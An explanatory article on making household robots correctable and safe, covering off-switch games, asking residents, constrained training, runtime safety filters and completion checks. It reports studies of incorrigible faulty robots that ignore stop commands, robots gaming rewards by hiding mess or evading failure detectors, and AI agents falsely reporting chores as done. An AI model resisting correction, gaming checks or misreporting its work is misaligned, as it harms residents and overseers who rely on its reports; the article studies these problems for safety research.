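Suppose a robot finds papers on the living-room floor that have a 90% chance of being rubbish. The robot gains 1 point for binning rubbish, loses 20 for binning papers that someone wants, and loses 0.5 for asking the resident.

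| Action | If rubbish (90%) | If wanted (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin them at once | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as the resident says | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The robot does best by asking, even though the papers are probably rubbish. If *p* is the probability that they are rubbish, binning is worth 21*p* − 20 and asking is worth *p* − 0.5. Asking is best when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.975. The robot should leave the papers alone if *p* is lower, and bin them without asking if *p* is higher.

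Accepting a correction has value for the same reason. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. If *U* is the plan's value to the person, and the person stops the plan exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0) over the robot's beliefs about *U*. This is at least as much as acting at once or switching off is worth, and more than either if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish gains nothing by letting the resident stop it.

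Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, a robot might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

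### When the resident makes mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the resident answers correctly. If the resident is wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because they answer without looking up, asking is worth 0.81 − 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.11. If they are wrong more than about 14% of the time, leaving the papers alone is better. A robot will bin things it should have left if it overestimates the resident's reliability, and ignore good advice if it underestimates it. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

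A robot can allow for a person's mistakes if it has a realistic model of how that person behaves. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve assistance games without assuming that the person is rational. Somebody must still supply the model, though, and a robot that has learned how one family behaves could misread another.

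### When the right answer isn't among the possibilities

A more serious objection is that the robot can learn only preferences that its designers included as possibilities. In one game from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, an action is truly worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips the sign, so it calculates 2 + 52θ. This is greater than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other games can't offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

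Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better. In the papers example, the same error would give binning wanted papers a value of +20. When the resident shouts "Stop, I need those!", the robot becomes more certain that the papers are wanted, so it calculates a higher expected value for binning them.

One reply is to give the robot a wider range of possible preferences. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible preferences is intractable, so designers will need approximations, which can also contain errors. Another reply is to make the robot obey a stop command without calculating whether it should. In Carey's game, this lets the person earn 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot may avoid the situation in which the command works, if it can. *Human Control* (2023), a later analysis of these proposals,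 said that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system a reason to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

The objection weakens the claim that uncertainty is enough to make a robot correctable. Asking about the papers is still useful, because designers can easily include both possibilities in that case.

### Computing what to do, and a test in Minecraft

For years, assistance games could also be solved only in tiny examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a game can be rewritten as a planning problem for a single decision-maker, but the problem's hidden states include every combination of a world state and a possible θ. Malik and colleagues then reduced the complexity by an exponential factor. Even so, most later experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer.

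*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much larger problem. In its version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant can't see which. Each block correctly placed or removed earns both players a point, and each mistake loses them one.

A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated person, alongside an assistant that had learned by copying a human helper:

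| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the copying assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After it built walls too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

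The experiments also show how much an assistant's performance depends on the model of the person it trains with. Simulated people who only maximized their reward built much faster than real people, and assistants trained with them performed worst with the other simulated people. The best training partners combined recordings of real players with planning. The recordings came from just five people, so a useful model may not need a huge amount of data, at least for a task as structured as building a house.

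Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a version of the standard method that rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. A home robot rewarded for each plate it puts away would have the same reason to block the resident's path to the dishwasher.

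The results are strong evidence that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals. They don't resolve Carey's objection, because the training program had the correct plan for every practice house and any plan could be expressed in blocks. Nobody has such a plan for a family's wishes. A misplaced block is also easy to remove, while a letter thrown out with the rubbish is hard to recover.

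### Deciding when to interrupt

Questions are useful only if residents tolerate them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for limiting how often a robot asks. A language model proposes several next steps and scores each one. Developers first collect about 400 example situations in which they know the right step, then find a score that the right step reaches in, say, 85% of them. In use, the robot keeps every proposed step that reaches this score. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

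Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both exceed the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.10, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. With a small adjustment for the limited number of examples, this method guarantees that the robot will choose the right step at least 85% of the time, even if the language model's scores are poor, though poor scores make the robot ask more questions.

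Ren and colleagues tested the method on physical robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target for correct plans | Trials with a question | Tasks completed | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 92% | 74% | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 67% | 76% | 51% |

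Asking helped a lot, but the robots asked in most trials. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks because of failures in vision or grasping, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that people answer honestly and correctly and that situations resemble those in the examples, which may not be true in a new home. It limits how often the robot is wrong but not how much harm it does, so the 15% of cases it allows the robot to get wrong could include every important letter.

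Newer methods put an explicit price on questions. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by

*U* = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

This score discourages needless questions, but it treats all mistakes alike. In the earlier example, a robot that always bins the papers is right 90% of the time and scores 0.9, while one that always asks is right every time but scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A measure of how well a robot asks questions can therefore be a proxy too, and training a robot to maximize this one would teach it to throw away wanted papers.

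*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives the robot a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after it asks a question and then gradually falls. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs the penalty. This spaces out the questions, but uncertainty doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. Odds of 90 to 10 are equally uncertain whether the robot is choosing between two mugs or deciding whether to throw away a birth certificate.

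People differ in how they feel about being asked. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home while teaching a robot about them. Participants chose what to teach, answered questions afterwards, or answered questions during the task through smart glasses. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the methods, but participants spent less effort working out what the robot still needed to know when it asked the questions. Some found questions during the task disruptive, though 11 of the 18 ranked answering during the task first. The system also stores the answers, so a resident shouldn't have to explain more than once which mug is theirs.

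### Residents who disagree

An assistance game has one person and one θ, but many homes have several people. One resident may want the papers gone while another wants to keep them, and a robot that asks only the first will get a confident answer without learning about the disagreement. The original 2016 paper left the case of several people with competing objectives to future work. A robot could average the residents' wishes, give each person authority over their own belongings, or leave things alone until everyone agrees. Its designers have to choose among such rules, and making the robot uncertain about what each person wants doesn't tell them which rule is fair.

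*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how ten models that could serve as robot planners handle conflicts of this kind. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one scene, a robot clearing a storage area for donations and disposal finds its owner absorbed in a box of mementos. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

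Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When the instruction agreed with a model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction conflicted with that choice, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, because accuracy in the conflicting cases was still only 16% to 29% when the models had correctly identified which value an action served.

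This matters for any robot that asks questions, because asking is useful only if the answer changes what the robot does. A robot that asks about the papers and then bins them anyway gets −1.1 − 0.5 = −1.6, which is worse than binning them without asking. The weakness may be fairly easy to fix, since training one model on these scenes raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, although its test scenes came from the same process as its training scenes. Language models wrote the scenes and labelled the values. Most of the tested models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest planners.

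### Robots that act without being asked

Some residents would prefer a robot that notices what needs doing. Without an instruction to interpret, it has to infer the goal as well as the details. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) distinguish this from the easier case in which the robot knows the goal but not how the person will pursue it.

Developers had usually tested robots that act unprompted against fixed recordings of people's routines, counting a prediction as correct if it matched what the person did next. Patel and Chernova instead used three simulated households in which a language model played the resident and could accept, undo or redirect whatever the robot did. Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had scored above 0.6 out of 1 on recorded data, but they scored 0.22 and 0.002 with the simulated resident.

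The study also counted the actions the robot saved the resident, subtracted the extra actions needed to undo the robot's work, and divided the result by the number of actions the resident would have taken alone.

| Method | Net actions saved | Resident's actions disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| GAP, the new method | 17.7% | 11.7% |
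| Perfect knowledge of the routine | 44.4% | 8.2% |

With STREAK, a resident who would normally move 100 objects had to make about 160 more moves than the robot saved. A misplaced object created a situation unlike the recordings, which made the robot's next prediction worse. GAP infers the goals behind a resident's actions, estimates from past reactions which placements the resident will accept, and avoids repeating one that the resident has just undone. It treats each reaction as evidence about what the resident wants, much as a robot in an assistance game would.

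The exact figures depend heavily on the simulated resident. When a simpler simulated resident followed a script and never undid the robot's work, all four practical methods saved 17% to 31% of actions. The study also gives every action the same penalty, so moving a cereal bowl too early counts as being as bad as moving someone's medication. Before acting unasked, a robot in a real home would need to estimate the possible harm, as in the example of the papers.

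None of these experiments tested a robot in an occupied home. Inverse reward design and AssistanceZero were tested in simulated worlds, and in RobotValues, models choose from written lists of actions. KnowNo came closest, with tests in an office kitchen in 2023, but Ren and colleagues assumed that the person would always help faithfully. Nobody in these studies had lived with the robot long enough to start approving its requests without checking them.

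## Safety limits and completion checks outside the objective

Better rewards, penalties for disturbance and questions to the resident are all ways to improve the objective. A developer can instead accept that the objective will stay imperfect, limit the harm a robot can do in pursuing it, and check separately whether the chore got done.

### A limit instead of a price

A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose a robot has two ways to clear a table. The careful way earns 5 points and breaks nothing, while the fast way earns 9 points and breaks one glass each time. If the engineer subtracts 3 points for a broken glass, the fast way still earns 6, so training favours it. Subtracting 5 points instead leaves the fast way with 4, so training favours the careful way. But if someone later doubles the reward for clearing tables, the fast way earns 18 − 5 = 13 points and the careful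 way earns only 10.

Constrained training keeps the damage out of the score. The engineer defines a cost *c* alongside the reward *r*, and training looks for the policy that

maximizes E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ] subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

If *c* counts broken glasses and *d* is 0.1, this rules out a policy that always uses the fast way, whether that way earns 9 points or 9,000.

Training programs often enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty. The program subtracts λ*c* from the reward, raises λ while the average of *c* is above *d*, and lowers it while the average is below. In the example, λ settles at 4, where both methods are worth 5 points. If someone doubles the rewards, λ rises to 8, so the penalty for breaking a glass grows in proportion to what the robot could gain by breaking one.

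But the limit applies to an average, so the best policy under it still uses the fast way on one visit in ten and breaks a glass each time. This policy averages 0.1 broken glasses and 5.4 points per visit, instead of the 5 points the robot would earn without the fast way.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or both. It incurred a cost when, for example, it hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaged fragile items near its target, or touched a lit stove. The limit on this cost was 20% of the cost reached by an existing method that trains only for success. The table gives the success rate and average cost per attempt for that method, a version that subtracts the cost from the reward, and SafeVLA.

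| Task | Reward only | Reward minus cost | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The limit reduced the total cost by 83.58% and raised success by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with training for success alone. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. When they gave the robots nearly impossible tasks, the robot trained only for success had an average cost of 71.68, often because it collided with things repeatedly. SafeVLA's cost was 2.20, because it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

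These are large improvements, but a cost of 8.1 still means about eight safety violations per attempt, which may be far more than a family would accept. The protection also depended on which hazards the robot encountered in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost for finding objects was 5.01 instead of 1.85.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a limit on average cost still permits occasional serious violations. They count an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation, and by that standard SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of attempts to find and pick up an object. Their alternative estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state *s*. Leaving out discounting, this is

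*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [min over future moments of ℓ(*s*ₜ)],

where ℓ is a safety margin, such as the distance between a carried cup and the nearest obstacle, minus the distance it needs. If *V* is negative, every way of continuing leads to a violation. Training pursues the task reward only where the estimate is safely positive. Elsewhere, it ignores the reward and teaches the robot to get back to safety.

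This raised success on the same task to 49% and cut the average cost from 9.0 to 5.5. However, the margin comes from a vision-language model that scores images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The limit therefore depends on a learned model, which can score a scene wrongly just as a reward model can.

### Filters that act while the robot works

Constrained training influences how a policy tends to act, but it does not block a bad movement once the robot is operating in a home. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and argues for enforcing explicit limits during operation. A runtime filter does this by checking each command before it reaches the motors.

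Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter passes on the movement closest to the policy's command that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α(*h*) shrinks to zero at the boundary. Suppose *h* is the distance between a cup of water and the space above a laptop, and α(*h*) is half of *h* per second. At 20 centimetres, the cup may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second, so the filter slows a command for 15. At 4 centimetres the maximum is 2 centimetres per second, and at the boundary the cup can't move any closer. The size of the reward makes no difference, because the filter never calculates it.

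Someone still has to specify what counts as unsafe. A filter that uses only the shapes of objects prevents collisions, but it treats a cup of water and a dry sponge alike. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that also accounts for what the objects are. It makes a labelled 3D map of the scene and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which positions would be unsafe for the held object, where the robot should be cautious, and whether the object must stay upright. The robot may carry a sponge over a laptop but has to take a cup of water around it.

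People steered a real arm through several scenes, five times for each combination of scene and held object. The figures are the share of time the arm violated at least one limit.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Meaning-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |

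In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. The filter needn't slow the work down. In a small study, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 transfers per hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The zeros in the table show that the arm obeyed every limit on the language model's list, but not that the list was right. Brunke and colleagues also tested the model on a separate set of more than 50 known limits. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99% of the known limits, but only 60% of the limits it proposed were correct. A filter that enforced that list would block many harmless movements. When they asked for all the limits at once, the model found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct.

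*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a filter that derives its rules as a robot moves through an unfamiliar place. For example, a vision-language model might classify the floor around a wet-floor sign as off limits, based on camera images. Other software then locates the sign, marks the area on a map and passes the boundary to a barrier function.

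Researchers tested CORE on a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, with 15 trials in which the planned route was acceptable and 15 in which it led somewhere the robot shouldn't go. CORE did the right thing in 26 of the 30. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all 30 routes. In one of CORE's four failures, the vision-language model wrote an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the software misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place. The robot never crossed a correctly placed boundary.

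Thirty trials is a small sample, but enforcement never failed in the simulations either. Some simulated failures occurred because the model detected a hazard only after the robot had reached it. The model took about four seconds to assess an image, which is a long time if a child has just run into the room.

Both filters address physical danger, but many shortcuts are physically harmless. For example, neither would stop a robot from carrying the homework slowly and smoothly to the wrong drawer.

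### The cord around the pitcher

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how such limits can fail in a home. In its main example, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot follows its rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher, but as it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher onto the floor.

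The paper, published in October, separates two conditions for protection. Validity means the active limits still express the real requirement in the current situation. Viability means the robot still has a way to obey them. The lamp example is a failure of validity, since obeying "don't touch the pitcher" no longer keeps the robot from breaking it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't see where the cord runs should look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp.

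A limit can also fail when the robot's records are wrong. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. If its records count the rinse as complete, it may use the same cloth when the resident later asks it to wipe a pale chair, and spread paint on the chair. Tsai and colleagues argue that the restriction on the cloth should last until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean.

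Viability is easiest to see when a robot has to stop. In one experiment, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier. A robot that notices a person too late may have to choose between hitting them and splashing them, so "always stop" is a poor safety rule when the drink is hot.

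The household cases are thought experiments, and the paper reports no new tests. But the lamp example shows that a limit is also a specification and can be incomplete in the same way as a reward, which applies to every method in this section. The engineer who forgot the homework when writing the reward may forget the cord when writing the limits. A limit can also be too broad, like the rule that gave no reward if any unnamed drawer moved, which left the robot doing very little. A large model's general knowledge helps with writing limits, but the hazard tests with the cat and the microwave showed that a model can identify a danger when asked and still cause harm.

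Limits have some advantages over rewards. An engineer needs to describe only what is unacceptable, and much of that is the same for mopping, tidying and laundry. The engineer also doesn't have to decide how many clean tables would make up for a broken pitcher.

When the developer adds the limit also matters. If a policy is trained under a limit on contact between the arm and the glassware, it may learn to push a tray into the glasses, because this is fast and does not violate the limit. Training then reinforces the shortcut, just as it does with a faulty reward. If the developer adds the same limit as a filter after training, the policy has not been trained to get around it, though it may still do so by accident.

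### Checking the result in another way

A robot can stay within every safety limit and still leave the chore undone. The most direct protection is to check the result with a measurement that training never used. If the robot learned from a camera's view of the tabletop, a tester could open the drawers, lift the fruit bowl, count the plates in the dishwasher, or press a clean white cloth against the table. A policy that learned to make the table look clean on camera would probably fail these tests unless it had done the work.

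Residents can inspect too, but they need to look in places they would normally ignore. Suppose the robot uses the drawer on 20% of its weekly visits, and the resident opens the drawers after one visit in ten, chosen at random. The resident has a 2% chance of catching it on any given visit, and only a 45% chance of catching it at least once in 30 visits. Checking after half the visits raises the 30-visit chance to 96%. A developer with thousands of homes could estimate how often robots use the drawer from far fewer checks per home, if residents agreed to them.

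Failure detectors monitor the robot while it works. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the movement commands. Many policies plan movements in short overlapping batches, and ActProbe measures how large the commanded movements are and how much each new batch differs from the last where they overlap. A small network turns these two numbers into a probability of failure. After the first quarter of an attempt, ActProbe's AUROC on tasks it hadn't trained on was between 0.71 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. One version of *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the policy's internal signals, scored between 0.59 and 0.71.

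A test for erratic movement can catch a robot that is about to fumble a plate, but a robot that fails can also move smoothly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore combines such a test with a vision-language model that looks for stalled progress. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) compares camera images with images from normal runs. If something looks unfamiliar, the robot pauses, shifts its position slightly, then resets and tries again. This improved success on two real arms, although the robots sometimes began a recovery they didn't need.

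These detectors are much less suited to finding shortcuts. A robot that has learned to sweep everything into the drawer moves smoothly, makes steady visible progress and looks normal after enough practice. A detector like ActProbe also learns from attempts labelled as successes or failures. If the labels come from a check that accepts the drawer, the detector learns to classify the shortcut as a success.

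### When the robot reports that it has finished

Many robots now rely on a general-purpose AI agent to plan the work and decide when it is complete. Several studies from 2026 found that these agents' reports of completion are often false.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) gave agents manipulation tasks and asked them to state at the end whether they had succeeded. They could use camera images and readings from the robot, but couldn't see the verdict of the program that checked the result. One agent used a model called Astra and two used Opus models, with 75 attempts each. The published rates imply these counts:

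| Agent | Failed attempts | Failures reported as successes | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 20 | 3 | 5% |
| First Opus system | 38 | 13 | 27% |
| Second Opus system | 41 | 11 | 27% |

The last column matters most to a resident who is told "the table is clean". That report was nearly always true with Astra but false more than a quarter of the time with the other two. Some failed attempts ended without a report because the agent used up its budget.

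In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots and made most of their false claims of completion without looking at the scene again (70% for Claude Code and 92% for Codex). The images they already had were often enough to show the error. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had received recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Checking individual actions helped less. When the software reported which actions had failed, the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can successfully grasp and place every object but put them in the wrong places.

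*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) describes a case that resembles a wrong-object failure. An agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an eggplant, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and so reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress.

These results don't show that the agents were trying to deceive anyone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out that an agent may misjudge the scene, or may report success because that is how it usually ends a task. Some agents made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required result in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A household robot with this problem could clear the table and then keep moving around the kitchen.

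A second model that checks the final scene is an easy improvement, even if it uses the same camera. It won't find crumbs under the fruit bowl, because no picture shows them. If a company rewards its agent whenever the agent reports success, a false report becomes the easiest shortcut.

### Keeping a check out of training

A check is informative because the robot has had no opportunity to adapt to it. A developer who finds the homework in the drawer will naturally want to add a drawer check to the reward, and this may well stop the robot from using the drawer. But if the robot then starts putting things behind the sofa, it will pass both the camera and drawer checks, and the developer will need a third measurement to detect the new shortcut.

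Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe to speed up reinforcement learning in simulation, and matched ordinary training with 2.9 times fewer interactions. But if avoiding the detector's alarms increases a policy's reward, the policy can learn to make small, consistent movements whether or not the plate is secure, which would make the alarm less useful as a warning.

Residents' complaints can lose their value in the same way. Suppose a robot hides crumbs on 10% of visits and residents notice half of these. If the next policy copies only the visits without complaints, complaints fall to zero, but the robot still hides crumbs more than half as often as before.

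A check can become less reliable even if the developer never puts it in the reward. If a team trains 50 policies and releases the one with the best inspection score, it favours policies that happen to exploit mistakes in the inspection. This pressure is much weaker than thousands of training updates, but it grows each time the team reuses the same test. It is sensible to reserve some measurements for the final decision, have someone outside the training team run them, and replace them once they have influenced the design. The drawback is that the developer gives up information that could have made the robot better.

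### What standards and law require

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, on personal-care robots. ISO published it in 2014 and confirmed it in 2020. Tsai and colleagues, who still cite that edition, describe it as covering hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, when people use the robot as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

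The EU's binding Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, so the older rules still apply in early December 2026. Under the regulation, manufacturers will have to assess a machine's risks and meet a list of health and safety requirements before selling it. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so some home robots will have to meet those safety rules instead.

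Neither the standard nor the regulation sets a quality level for chores. A robot that hides crumbs under the fruit bowl injures nobody, and a resident who objects would have to rely on consumer law or the service contract. The distinction between safety and quality is less clear when poor work creates a hazard. If the robot wipes the table with a sponge that has touched raw chicken, the table may look clean and still make someone ill. A manufacturer's risk assessment could cover this hazard, but only if someone anticipates it.
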